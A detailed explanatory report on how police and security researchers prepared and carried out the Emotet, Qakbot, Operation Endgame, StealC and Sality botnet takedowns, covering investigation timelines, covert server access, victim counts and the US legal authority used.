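# The long preparation behind the Emotet, Qakbot and Operation Endgame takedowns, and how much of it a new autonomous AI threat would allow

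## Botnets, takedowns and the dates of the three operations

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and control as a group, usually without the owners' knowledge. The people who run the botnet, its operators, send instructions to every machine in it to spread spam, steal passwords and let in ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them.

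Police respond with takedowns, coordinated actions that remove the operators' control of a botnet or malware service. Three of the largest hit Emotet in January 2021, Qakbot in August 2023 and, under the name Operation Endgame, six malware services at once in May 2024. The visible part of each action lasted between a night and about three days, but the secret investigations behind them ran for much longer. It now matters how long they took and how much of that time a takedown really needs, because an AI system that carries out harmful operations on computer networks without a person directing each step might give police little or no warning. Any answer has to start with the dates, and the public record of them is less complete than the announcements suggest.

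### Loaders and the sale of access

The main purpose of the malware in all three operations was to install other malware on the machines it infected. Police and security companies call this kind of malware a loader, or dropper. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024) placed droppers at the first step of an infection chain. They reach a machine through an email attachment or a compromised website, or packaged with legitimate software, and install the payload. Then they fall idle or delete themselves to avoid detection by security software. Emotet and Qakbot instead stayed on the machine and kept receiving commands, which made each of them a botnet as well as a loader.

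The operators of a loader can sell access to infected computers and leave the extortion to others. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, reported in *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) that the Emotet group sold its break-ins to other criminals, including the groups behind the ransomware Ryuk and TrickBot, another loader. Qakbot's operators also charged for access. An FBI agent traced the money in one such case in an affidavit that the US Department of Justice (2023) released with parts blacked out. In June 2021 the ransomware group Conti attacked a company that had Qakbot on at least one computer in its network. The company paid about $100,000 in Bitcoin that August. In September a Qakbot administrator supplied a Bitcoin address for the case, and about $48,000 arrived there the same day, so Qakbot's operators seem to have taken close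 to half the ransom. Records on an administrator's computer linked such fees to about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

One loader can therefore give many gangs access to victims' computers, and police who shut it down remove that source of access for all of them. The FBI agent listed six ransomware groups that had used Qakbot this way. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024) links the six malware families of the first Endgame round to at least 15 ransomware groups.

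### From the infected machine to the operator

For example, an employee using an office computer opens an emailed Word document that looks like an invoice and clicks a prompt to "enable macros", which lets code hidden in the document run and install the loader. If the loader is Qakbot, it carries a list of 10 to 20 internet addresses and makes the computer try them in order every one to four minutes. This regular contact is called the beacon. Each address leads to a control server, a computer through which the operators send instructions to infected machines.

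The server that answers does not belong to the operators, though, and it issues no orders of its own. It relays traffic to a second server, which relays it to a third:

infected computer → Tier 1 server → Tier 2 server → Tier 3 server → operator

Qakbot's Tier 1 servers were other victims' computers, which the operators had turned into relays by installing an extra module. The operators rented the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers. Only the Tier 3 server controlled the botnet. From there an operator, or a customer who had bought access, could instruct the office computer to fetch a newer version of Qakbot or a piece of ransomware, and the instruction travelled back down the same chain. The traffic was encrypted along the whole chain, with keys that the operators held.

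*Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), an FBI agent's affidavit, describes almost the same design in Emotet. Its Tier 1 servers were mostly hacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware of Emotet. The malware carried dozens of these servers' addresses and sent a beacon roughly every fifteen minutes.

Tiered servers like these slow investigators down. Someone who examines the office computer finds only Tier 1 addresses, each of which leads to another victim. Seizing a few Tier 1 servers achieves little, because the malware tries the next one on its list. Police have to work inward through layers that may be in different countries to reach the server that controls the botnet.

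The same design has a weakness, because infected machines connect on their own and whoever controls the right server in the chain can wait for them. Police and security researchers exploit this with a sinkhole, a server that receives the machines' traffic and passes no commands on. In its affidavits on both Emotet and Qakbot, the FBI describes such a server as a "dead end" that records each machine's address, so that someone can warn the owner, but neither forwards the traffic nor captures its content.

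A sinkhole alone leaves the malware in place, with its old keys and list of addresses. In both cases police therefore also wrote a replacement file and delivered it through the botnet to cut infected machines off from the operators. Emotet's file changed the encryption keys and replaced the operators' server list with a list of police servers. A computer could receive the file only if it was switched on and contacted the server that held it.

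### Emotet, 26 January 2021

Emotet was first noticed in 2014 as a banking trojan, malware that steals from people's online bank accounts, and later grew into one of the biggest loaders. On 26 January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its infrastructure, several hundred servers around the world, and shut it down from the inside. Infected machines then connected to servers that police controlled. In Ukraine, investigators took control of the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators, according to a German police statement relayed in BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). Eurojust and Europol, the EU's police agency, announced the operation on 27 January.

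The start date depends on whose work is counted. The American part goes back to 2017, when Emotet got into the network of a school district in Northcarolina. The network was down for about two weeks, and the district lost more than $1.4 million. In the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the head of the FBI's Charlotte office said that the investigation began with this school system, which had quickly called its local FBI office. He said so again in the US Department of Justice's *Assistant U.S. Attorneys Eric L. Iverson and Anand P. Ramaswamy*, a notice about an award for two of the prosecutors. He gave no day or month either time. The infection happened in 2017, and it is a fair inference that the FBI opened its case the same year.

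The German investigation has a firmer start date: the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the ZIT, the cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutors, began investigating Emotet's operators in August 2018. They first found servers in Germany, and the data on those led them to more servers in other European countries. They obtained further data by asking those countries for legal assistance.

The British account is vaguer about the start date. The National Crime Agency said in *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) that it had worked with partners for "nearly two years" to map the infrastructure, which puts the start in early 2019. Canada started last. The RCMP (2021), the Canadian federal police, dated its Project CIPHER from March 2020.

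The same takedown can correctly be said to have taken ten months, about two years, two and a half years, or more than three, depending on the starting point. The FBI counts from a victim's phone call, Germany from a criminal case, Britain from a joint mapping effort, and Canada from a project to develop techniques for seizing evidence, which began when other forces already knew a good deal about the target.

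Nobody has published the date on which police first got inside Emotet's servers. The closest evidence is in Newman's affidavit, where he wrote that foreign police had gained lawful access to some of the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers and had used it to identify about 1.6 million computers with an active infection between 1 April 2020 and 22 January 2021. The first of those dates could be the day the police began to watch, but it could equally be the date of the oldest records on a server they entered later, or just a convenient cut-off. It is therefore only a hint about when they gained access.

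The American warrants are easier to date. Newman's application of 22 February 2021 followed three earlier ones, which together covered delivery of the replacement file from about 26 January. Their case numbers all begin with 21, so the first warrant must date from January 2021. Newman asked for two more weeks because thousands of infected computers in the United States had still not received the file.

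### Qakbot, 25 August 2023

Qakbot was much older. *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023), by the security foundation Shadowserver, traces it to around 2007, first as a banking trojan and later as a distribution network for other criminals' malware. In an indictment that the US Department of Justice announced after the takedown, prosecutors put the start of its development in 2008 and alleged that the botnet was used against thousands of computers from 2019 onward. The FBI led the operation against it, called Duck Hunt, which involved seven countries. Police deactivated the infrastructure on the night of Friday 25 August 2023, according to DutchNews.nl's *International police operation takes out Qakbot malware* (2023). The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which instructed infected computers to download a file that removed Qakbot. The public heard about the operation on Tuesday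 29 August, when the operators had presumably known for four days that something was wrong.

No agency has said when the Qakbot investigation opened. The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives no date, and neither does the public version of the FBI affidavit. Eurojust's *Malware network that infected more than 700.000 victims* (2023) also gives no date, though it mentions one coordination meeting that Eurojust hosted to share evidence and prepare the operation.

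The FBI agent wrote that about 700,000 computers worldwide had an active infection between September 2022 and 15 June 2023, so the bureau had a way of counting them by that summer at the latest. The explanation of how it did so is blacked out. In France, a letter to victims on the government's help site, Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2023), carries the Paris prosecutors' case number, 22109001168. If the leading 22 stands for the year, as seems plausible, a French case existed in 2022. The operators themselves kept the payment records from October 2021, so those records don't show when the FBI first read them.

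Of the three operations, Qakbot has the least evidence to support the phrase "years of preparation". The phrase may well be accurate, since the FBI had entered the administrators' computers, learned the encryption keys and tested two pieces of its own software, and so had clearly started before the month of the takedown. But only about a year of observation can be documented, and even that depends on interpreting September 2022 as the date it began.

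The final legal steps began on 21 August, four days before the action, when the FBI agent swore the affidavit for the infected computers and asked for fourteen days to distribute the files. A further application followed on 23 August and concerned servers on a company's premises. The US Department of Justice (2023) released both documents.

### Operation Endgame, May 2024

The first Endgame round targeted six malware families at once: IcedID, SystemBC, Bumblebee, SmokeLoader, Pikabot and Trickbot. Police took down or disrupted more than 100 servers, searched 16 properties and arrested four people. Riehle dated the action to 27 to 29 May 2024, while the German Federal Ministry of the Interior gave only 28 and 29 May. *Operation Endgame*, a German news report by heise, gave the same two dates as the ministry and described the searches as the last stage of a lengthy investigation.

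Accounts differ on when work on Operation Endgame began. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) dates the investigations to the takedown of Emotet in January 2021. German authorities said the operation began in 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Global police operation strikes against malware infrastructure*. Eurojust has since given two start dates for its own support, rather than for the investigation: 2022 in *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), which reports on a later round, and 2024 in *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (May 2025).

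These dates can mostly be reconciled. Some of the Endgame suspects had earlier helped to run Emotet, and investigators were still looking into Emotet itself. The inquiry into those people could have continued directly from January 2021, and a joint operation against a list of malware families could have taken shape a year or more later. In that case, the detective work began in 2021 and Endgame began as a project in 2022. The year 2024 fits only if it refers to the round that Eurojust was then announcing. None of the agencies has said this explicitly.

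A joint operation against six families also took more coordination. Eurojust organised five meetings for Endgame but mentioned only one for Qakbot. Each country in Endgame had its own target to prepare. According to the Tribunal de Paris' *Opération cyber internationale Endgame* (2024), French investigators identified the administrator of SystemBC and mapped its servers with help from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, then coordinated the dismantling of dozens of them. The Paris prosecutors gave no dates for that work.

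The targets differed widely in age. Researchers at the security company Secureworks told CyberScoop that SmokeLoader had been in use for nearly 15 years, and that IcedID had appeared in inboxes almost constantly from mid-2017 until November 2023, when its own operators dismantled the botnet. The police action in which IcedID was a named target came six months later.

### Lead time and execution phase

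This section compares the operations by lead time and execution phase. Lead time is the time from the start of an investigation to the first action that the botnet's operators can notice. The execution phase runs from that action until police have cut the operators' control channels. It excludes cleaning the infected machines, which can continue for weeks afterwards. In the table, "not public" marks a date that appears in neither the agencies' statements nor the court filings.

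| Operation | Malware first seen | Investigation opened | Access gained | Authority obtained | Action | Clean-up finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | 2014 | FBI: 2017; Germany: August 2018; UK: about early 2019; Canada: March 2020 | Not public (infection data from 1 April 2020) | US: January 2021, new application on 22 February; elsewhere: not public | 26 January 2021 | After 22 February 2021 |
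| Qakbot | 2007 or 2008 | Not public (French case perhaps 2022) | Not public (before 21 August 2023; infection data from September 2022) | US: applications of 21 and 23 August 2023; elsewhere: not public | 25 August 2023, announced 29 August | Not public (under way on 29 August 2023) |
| Endgame, first round | SmokeLoader: about 2009; IcedID: mid-2017 | January 2021 (Eurojust) or 2022 (Germany) | Not public | Not public | 27 to 29 May 2024 | Not public |

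Emotet's lead time was about 29 months, based on the German dates. Endgame's was 40 months based on Eurojust's account, or between 17 and 29 months if the work began in 2022. Qakbot's cannot be calculated. "Years of preparation" is therefore a fair description of Emotet and very probably of Endgame. The access column has the most gaps, which is a problem because access dates would best separate the time police spent getting in from the time they spent inside.

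The execution phases were short, but "hours" is an imprecise description. Police statements give the dates of the actions but no clock times. Qakbot's took a single night, which is closest to that description, Emotet's took no more than a day as far as anyone has said, and Endgame's took two or three days. The beacon intervals suggest how quickly individual machines could be cut off. Once the police servers were in place, a Qakbot computer that was switched on would contact them within about four minutes, and an Emotet computer within about fifteen. Delivery of Emotet's file was still going on nearly four weeks later, partly because some machines had been switched off.

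Lead time, measured like this, counts calendar months, so it includes waiting, dead ends and work on other things as well as the steps the takedown needed. KSL NewsRadio reported from unsealed court records that one of the FBI's search warrants in the Emotet case produced nothing, and the hosting company GoDaddy declined to comment on why. The German investigators depended on other countries' answers to their requests for legal assistance, and nobody has published how long those requests waited.

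Some of the work on Emotet was meant to identify and convict people rather than to take the botnet down. The National Crime Agency led the financial side of the case and followed $10.5 million through one virtual-currency platform over a two-year period. This probably helped with the takedown too, since the agency could see what the group paid for its infrastructure and found further servers, but investigators could perhaps have cut the botnet off without most of it.

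If police want to hit six malware families in the same week, they have to hold the first case that is ready until the last one is. It is not known whether this delayed any part of Endgame, but the end of IcedID in November 2023 shows that a target can disappear while an investigation is still running.

The lead times above also understate the preparation, because they count only from when a police force opened its case. By then, other people had often been studying the malware for years, and investigators began with that knowledge. Emotet was about three years old when it reached the North Carolina school district and four when the German case began. Qakbot had circulated for some fifteen years before August 2023, long enough for researchers to build a detailed public history of its versions.

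## Gaining covert access and mapping the servers

Investigators learned from public research how Emotet and Qakbot behaved on an infected computer, but not which servers sent the commands, where the operators kept their backups or who the operators were. To find that out, police had to reach the servers behind the relays without being noticed. For Emotet, the best-documented case, this took most of the lead time, and the last step depended on a decision by the criminals.

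### What police had to find out

If the operators keep even one working route to the infected machines, they can use it to retake the botnet, so police had to sort the servers by function before acting against any of them. The criminals used some of Emotet's several hundred servers to control infected machines and resell data, some to infect new victims, and some to keep police and security companies at a distance, according to a statement by the Dutch police and prosecutors in Privacy-Web's *Internationale politieoperatie LadyBird botnet Emotet wereldwijd ontmanteld*.

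Police also needed the keys to the encrypted traffic between infected machines and control servers. They needed to know how the malware updated itself too, because they planned to deliver their own file through an update. Emotet's operators had made both tasks harder by running three separate networks, known as epochs, each with its own victims, servers, encryption keys and update times. A machine in one epoch could not communicate with the other two, so knowing one epoch well was not enough to take over the rest.

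Dutch police also found backup files on some of the servers they examined, and warned that the group could have used such files to restart fairly quickly after a seizure. If investigators had missed the backups, the botnet could have returned within weeks of an otherwise successful raid.

Finally, investigators wanted a list of victims to warn and the names of the operators to arrest. Police can cut off a botnet without either, because the infected machines contact its servers on their own, regardless of who used to be in charge. But in the Qakbot case, investigators got in through the operators' own computers, so police can't always separate the search for people from the work on the servers.

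### Emotet: the map came long before the access

The operators ran Emotet from control panels on its Tier 3 servers, behind the two layers of relays. Police in several countries worked inward from the outside.

The German case began with a lucky find, which the Frankfurt prosecutor Linda Bertram described in *Gefangen im Netz* (2022), a lecture to computer scientists. The BKA had learned of a server in Brazil that supplied further malware to Emotet's victims, and anyone could read its log files. The logs pointed to a machine in Germany that was part of Emotet's infrastructure. The ZIT took over the investigation and put that machine under surveillance, but it was a dead end. The BKA got good leads by taking the malware itself apart, and surveillance of many more servers followed.

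The Dutch police opened their own case in July 2019, after a warning from the American authorities. The team's leader, Marijn Schuurbiers, and an investigator using the pseudonym Peter later described the case to Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication. That summer, about 200 new versions of Emotet's malware appeared every day, nearly three times as many as in 2018. The infrastructure was also "constantly changing", according to Bertram, so any map of the servers needed continual correction.

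The Dutch team had outside help. Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who published their findings on Emotet on a website and on Twitter, signed confidentiality agreements and then traded information with the police. The police shared what they saw in the traffic of the botnet's servers, but not personal data about suspects. The specialists explained the latest versions of the malware and how the network functioned. Security companies deliberately let decoy computers get infected and worked backwards from what arrived. The police also had wiretaps on some of the control servers through their foreign partners.

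By April 2020, after nine months, the team had a very good picture of the infrastructure, including its division into epochs, but could still only listen. The two control servers they later entered were in Russia, where Dutch police have no power to hack and where, according to a separate Computable article, requests for legal assistance produce no results.

In late September 2020 the criminals moved two of their three main control servers from Russia to a hosting company in the Netherlands. Schuurbiers thought that the servers handled too much traffic to keep running well in their old location, and that the group wanted more powerful machines near a major internet hub. The police began tapping the new servers in October. In December, with permission from the prosecutors, they broke into them at night, when the operators were less active. Dozens of police experts worked on the operation.

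The date of this break-in comes from the interviews, because the official announcements and the American court filings leave it out. The Dutch case had been open for 17 months when police entered the main servers, and the German one for 28. The takedown came on 26 January 2021, four to eight weeks later. Investigators therefore spent very little of the preparation inside the main servers. They spent most of it mapping the servers and then, for about half a year, unable to get in despite having a good map.

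Schuurbiers attributed the success to international cooperation, which let each country use the others' knowledge and legal powers, and did not want the move to get all the credit. He has a point, since a team that had not mapped the network might have missed the servers' arrival and would probably not have got inside them within three months. The FBI's experience also supports him. It had tracked Emotet since 2017 but, as CyberScoop reported in *FBI leaned on Dutch cops’ hacking in Emotet disruption*, could not reach the infrastructure on its own and relied on the Dutch break-in. Still, cooperation had not got anyone into those two servers while they were in Russia, so even with their preparation the police had to wait for the criminals to move them.

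Once inside, the team could see how the operators started new infection campaigns, how they stole login details from machines they already controlled, and which servers kept the operation running. The team had learned from network traffic which machines were communicating, but much less about what the operators were doing or why.

### Counting and identifying the victims

The same access let police find victims. Emotet's malware carried the keys needed to communicate with its servers, so Newman reasoned that any computer communicating successfully with the inner tiers was infected. Foreign police used this method to reach their figure of 1.6 million computers. More than 45,000 of them appeared to be in the United States and still infected.

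The count starts on 1 April 2020, eight months before the Dutch police entered the main servers, so part of it must come from older records, taps or servers that police had reached earlier. In that same month the Dutch team had its map and began sending regular reports on Emotet to Interpol, so the date may just mark the start of systematic collection.

Figures like these are inexact because investigators record internet addresses rather than computers. The count can be too low because, as the FBI noted in the Qakbot case, one address can serve several computers, such as all the devices in a home. It can also be too high, because many providers periodically give customers new addresses, so one infected laptop can appear as several victims. Researchers' decoys probably inflate it slightly too. The length of time a count covers matters most. The 1.6 million covers nearly ten months, whereas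 Bertram reported that police redirected more than 50,000 systems to their own servers when they took over Emotet. She did not say how long that count ran, but far fewer machines seem to have been in contact with the botnet at the end than had been infected over the year.

### Qakbot: in through the administrators' computers

Qakbot's outer layer was even harder to track than Emotet's. Web servers like Emotet's relays tend to stay at one address, but people switch off, replace or clean the kind of computers that relayed Qakbot's traffic, so the set of relays presumably changed all the time. The first step in the FBI's takeover plan was to work out which machines were serving as Tier 1 at that moment.

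The FBI avoided this problem by starting from the other end of the chain. An agent wrote in an affidavit dated 21 August 2023 that the bureau had gained access to much of Qakbot's infrastructure, including computers its administrators used, but did not explain how (US Department of Justice, 2023). Don Alway, who ran the FBI's Los Angeles office, said at the time that investigators had got into an online panel that criminals used to monitor and control the botnet (Krebs on Security, 2023).

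The most valuable thing the FBI obtained was the set of encryption keys, which the agent implied only the administrators had known until then. With the keys and a detailed understanding of Qakbot's built-in commands, the FBI could use its own computer to send a relay an instruction that the malware would accept as genuine. The Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers were all outside the United States, and the FBI's plan for redirecting the botnet did not require control of any of them. The Emotet team had needed control of the main servers because infected machines collected their updates there.

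The administrators' computers also led to servers that no infected machine would ever have contacted. Two days after the first affidavit, the FBI applied for the contents of eight servers at four hosting companies in the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) shows what a Bureau computer scientist had worked out about them:

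- One server ran 12 virtual machines (separate simulated computers on one physical machine), each with a different antivirus program. The administrators had sent each other screenshots that seemed to show a test, in which one of these programs caught a malicious OneNote file. The agent believed they used the server to check whether new versions of Qakbot would escape detection. A second server was probably the web page through which they reached it.
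- A third server, at another company, appeared to serve the same kind of testing.
- Two servers belonged to a phishing operation. The FBI had found campaigns named after Trump, Biden and Obama in Qakbot's records.
- Two more appeared to hold email stolen from two companies, 333 gigabytes from one and 55 from the other, which the group was sorting and converting into a more readable format.

None of these servers controlled the botnet, so someone who mapped Qakbot only by following its traffic inward could have found every tier and still missed them. The operators would then have kept their test laboratory and stolen mail, making it easier to rebuild. The servers could also contain evidence of who the operators were, which gave prosecutors a separate reason to want them.

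The FBI has never announced when it gained access to the administrators' computers, but the affidavit on the eight servers also helps narrow down the date. The agent wrote that the bureau had tested some of the servers from outside in June 2023 and found them still open, so the administrators probably still controlled them. The FBI knew of those servers through the administrators' computers, so it must have been reading the computers by June, at least two months before the takedown. The latest activity the agent described on those computers was from April 2023. The FBI may have copied their contents around then, or the agent may just not have chosen any later examples.

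### Endgame and the StealC panels

Much less is public about how police gained access in the first Endgame round. According to Security Management's Dutch report *Meerdere botnets ontmanteld in grootste internationale operatie tegen ransomware ooit*, the operation consisted of seven investigations into different suspects and botnets, and police had identified several million infected computers over the preceding year. There is no public account of how they gained the access behind that figure or how long each investigation took.

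A later round shows this work more clearly, because security researchers wrote about their own part in it. In June 2026, Endgame targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and can also install other malware. Its developers had sold it as a service since January 2023. Each customer received software to set up a control server with a web panel, and ran their own thefts from there. StealC was therefore used by hundreds of small, separate operations, with no single control server to find.

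Researchers at the security companies Proofpoint and IBM X-Force took advantage of this sameness. Proofpoint's *StealC You Later* (2026) explains that every copy of StealC contains the address of the panel it reports to, an identifier for the batch it came from, and the keys it uses. The researchers gathered as many copies as they could, from their own systems and from collections that security companies share, ran them in isolated test environments and extracted these settings automatically. This gave them a list of panels that they could keep up to date and group by customer.

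They also built an imitation client, a program that contacted panels as if it were a newly infected computer. Panels that accepted it revealed where StealC's customers kept the additional malware they wanted to install. The researchers downloaded and examined these programs, and found more than a dozen malware families. In one case, the chain of downloads ended in LockBit Black, a type of ransomware. When two panels sent victims to the same download address, the researchers could suspect that the same people ran both.

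In early 2026, while working with police, the researchers found a security flaw in StealC's panel software. They wrote and tested a tool to exploit it, which police later used to search and seize StealC's servers. Because every customer ran the same software, one flaw gave access to many servers at once, whereas the Emotet and Qakbot investigators had to find a way into particular machines.

The advantage was fragile, though. StealC's developers patched the flaw in February, about four months before police announced the action. Proofpoint did not explain how the tool remained useful after that. Either police got into the panels before the patch, or they relied on customers who had not installed it, or both. The developers may have had their own reasons to look for flaws. According to SpyCloud, a company that trades in data about stolen passwords, the security firm CyberArk had published a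 different flaw in the same panel in January, and Proofpoint found signs that one StealC customer had used the flaw to rob others.

Proofpoint and Europol reported different totals for the operation against StealC and Amadey, a loader that criminals often used alongside it. Proofpoint reported 296 servers and 66 domains, while Europol reported 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). Europol probably included actions by partners that Proofpoint left out, but neither explained the difference. With some help from AI, Microsoft's investigators had found that the two malware families shared infrastructure, although separate groups had developed them.

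### Sality, a botnet without a control server

Unlike these botnets, Sality did not depend on servers that somebody could find, enter or seize. It first appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and its operator later turned it into a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected machines pass instructions directly to each other. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, the security company that led the technical work, explains how the machines stayed connected. Each one kept a limited list of "super peers", infected computers that others could reach from the internet, and checked every 40 minutes which of them were still online. The operator's instructions spread through these super peers to the other infected machines. Sality had two such networks, which used different keys and incompatible versions of the protocol.

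Removing servers one by one does little to a network like this. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that Europol had supported efforts since 2017 to identify and take down infrastructure linked to Sality wherever it turned up, yet the botnet was still working nine years later. At its peak, it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines.

On the other hand, CrowdStrike's researchers could join Sality's network as apparent members without breaking in, because its machines accepted any reachable computer that answered correctly in their protocol, with no check on who ran it. The researchers had to understand the protocol exactly, which was hard. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike told Reuters that this took extensive reverse-engineering, the reconstruction of how a program works from its finished code, and that it was the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever done. The Record's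 *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* relayed his remarks.

On 31 August 2026 the company and its partners replaced the genuine super peers on the infected machines' lists with sinkholes, starting with the lists on the super peers themselves. The team could not contact most other infected machines directly because they were behind firewalls, so it had to wait for them to check in. More than 15,000 machines lost contact with the operator. Machines could still have fetched malware from addresses they had already received, so police in the United States and three European countries acted against domains linked to Sality at the same time, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

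Sality accepts new software only if it carries the operator's digital signature, which requires a private key that only the operator holds. CrowdStrike could therefore change which machines communicated with each other, but it presumably could not have sent the infected machines an uninstaller, and the malware stayed on them.

Knowledge of Sality also stayed accurate and useful for an unusually long time. Its operator could not easily update the protocol, since a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files, and CrowdStrike found it behaving as it had twenty years earlier. By contrast, Emotet analysts had to keep up with 200 new versions a day, and the StealC flaw was useful on fully updated panels for only weeks.

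The nine years since 2017 are therefore not a measure of how long a peer-to-peer takedown takes. The technique was not new, since CrowdStrike compared it to the actions against the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. The partners have said that they held weekly calls in the weeks before the final operation, but not when work on it began. Sality may have been a low priority. CrowdStrike put the operator's known takings from stolen cryptocurrency at a minimum of about $150,000, a small fraction of the ransoms linked to Qakbot. The operator is still at large and the authorities have not publicly identified them, so the takeover did not depend on an arrest.

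### Why the access had to stay secret

Police who have entered a control server can lose their advantage as soon as the operators notice, because the operators can change the keys, restore the network from a backup, or move. For Emotet, a move would have been enough. The Dutch police had access because two servers had moved to the Netherlands, and the group could have moved them back to Russia. This was a real possibility, since the police described the group as well organised and quick to respond to changing circumstances.

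The FBI agent in the Qakbot case raised similar concerns with the court. If the bureau told victims immediately that it was searching their computers, he wrote, the news would probably reach the administrators, who could destroy evidence, change their behaviour, warn their associates and flee. He asked permission to delay the notice for up to thirty days after the operation. The application for the eight servers sought an order forbidding the hosting company, whose customer was the botnet's administrator, to tell anyone about the warrant for up to a year.

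Secrecy also slowed the work. The Dutch police had to have outside specialists sign agreements before exchanging findings with them, and had to wait for quiet hours before entering a server. Secrecy limited how the police could use what they knew, too, which left other people worse off.

### What the watching cost

After a loader infects a company's network, the criminals who buy access to it usually take a while to explore it and start the ransomware. Police who can see the botnet's traffic may learn of the infection before the company does, in time to warn it. The Dutch team told Computable that this put them in a dilemma, because a warning might prevent an attack but reveal their presence, while keeping quiet would let them learn more about how the criminals worked.

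The team decided to warn victims as quickly as possible, without revealing the investigation. From April 2020 it also sent detailed information about Emotet through the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre to Interpol's cyber desk, first monthly and later every two weeks. Warning victims seems the right choice, and it was probably less risky than it might appear. Companies found and removed Emotet all the time, so the operators would not have learned much from one more removal. But the team gave no figures for how many companies it warned or how many acted on the warning, and the infections it could not see or trace to an owner continued.

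The harm Qakbot did while the FBI had covert access can be roughly estimated. The US attorney Martin Estrada said that the botnet had played a part in 40 ransomware attacks in 18 months, which cost victims more than $58 million. That averages about two attacks and $3.2 million a month. The FBI was evidently already reading the administrators' computers by mid-June 2023, and the takedown came on 25 August. At the average rate, Qakbot would have played a part in about five attacks in that time, with losses of about $7.5 million.

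This estimate could be too high or too low. Nobody has published a list of that summer's attacks, and some of the ransomware groups would have bought access elsewhere if Qakbot had disappeared in June. But the $58 million appears to cover only ransoms, which can be a small part of the damage. One company that Black Basta attacked in February 2023, after a Qakbot infection, paid about $3 million and reported losses of more than $10 million. It is unknown whether the FBI had its access by then and could have warned that company.

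The FBI used at least some of those ten weeks to finish and test its software and to trace the supporting servers. If it had acted earlier with an untested file, it could have damaged the machines it was trying to free. Whether ten weeks was the right amount is unclear, because the documents don't separate the time the FBI needed from the time it spent waiting for partners or a convenient date.

StealC, too, went on stealing data almost until police announced the action on 24 June 2026. The stolen data recovered in the operation covers 4 July 2025 to 16 June 2026, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2026). The researchers had found the flaw in the panels around the start of 2026, so people went on losing passwords for months while police and their partners prepared. The Dutch police counted more than 24 million stolen logins from 384,000 computers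 on the seized servers, and set up a page where people could check whether theirs were included. An early raid on a few panels would have spared some of these people, but it would also have given every other StealC customer a reason to install the patch.

Emotet differs somewhat because the Dutch police had only a short time in which they could choose between acting at once and staying hidden. Before December 2020, they could warn victims but could not have taken over the main servers. Most of the harm Emotet did during the investigation was therefore due to their lack of access, and only the harm of the last four to eight weeks can have resulted from their staying hidden.

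## Obtaining legal authority in several countries

Once police could watch Emotet and Qakbot from the inside, they knew most of what a takeover required, but they still needed legal authority to carry it out. Breaking into a server, copying its contents or changing software on someone else's computer is a crime without permission, even for police. A judge or prosecutor can usually give that permission only for their own country, and both botnets had servers and victims in many countries.

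The American court papers show in most detail how this worked. FBI agents needed a different legal instrument for almost every act:

| Act | Permission the FBI sought | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Searching infected computers, copying keys and server lists from them, replacing parts of the malware | Search warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | 14 days to carry it out |
| Recording the addresses of machines that contact a police server | Separate "pen register" order, for servers in the United States | Not stated in the applications |
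| Copying the contents of servers rented from American hosting companies | Warrant under 18 U.S.C. § 2703 | 10 days for the company to deliver, 120 days for the FBI to search |
| Taking cryptocurrency | Seizure warrant under civil and criminal forfeiture law | Any time of day or night |
| Telling computer owners later than usual | Permission within the search warrant | 30 days |
| Keeping a hosting company from telling its customer | Order within the warrant to the company | Up to one year |

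For each warrant, the agents had to show probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to expect to find evidence of a crime or property linked to one.

The table does not include the legal authority under which the FBI entered the Qakbot administrators' computers at least two months before the takedown. The agent's affidavit on the infected machines, which the US Department of Justice released, does not explain what that authority was. The Qakbot permissions with public dates all come from the last five days, so they do not show how long the legal work took.

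### Rule 41 and the five districts

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. For a long time, it generally let magistrate judges, who handle most federal warrants, approve searches only in their own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* lists four exceptions, for property about to leave the district, terrorism cases, tracking devices, and American territories and diplomatic missions. None of these fitted a botnet. The Justice Department argued that in a large case it would have to apply to all 94 federal districts, which was "impossible as a practical matter".

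The department proposed a change in September 2013. The Supreme Court approved it in April 2016, and it took effect on 1 December 2016, as Coppage, in *The New Rule 41*, records. Paragraph (A) of the new text covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means. Paragraph (B) covers botnets, and the Emotet and Qakbot applications both relied on it. It has several elements:

- **The crime.** The investigation must concern a particular offence, causing damage to computers under 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5). Both applications used the part of it that covers people who knowingly send code and intentionally cause damage with it.
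- **The judge.** Activities related to the crime may have occurred in the judge's district. Emotet had infected a school district in the Middle District of North Carolina, and Qakbot had victims in the Central District of California.
- **The act.** The judge may allow officers to use remote access to search storage media and to seize or copy information, inside or outside the district.
- **Protected computers.** The machines must be used in, or affect, interstate or foreign commerce. Both agents argued that a connection to the internet was enough.
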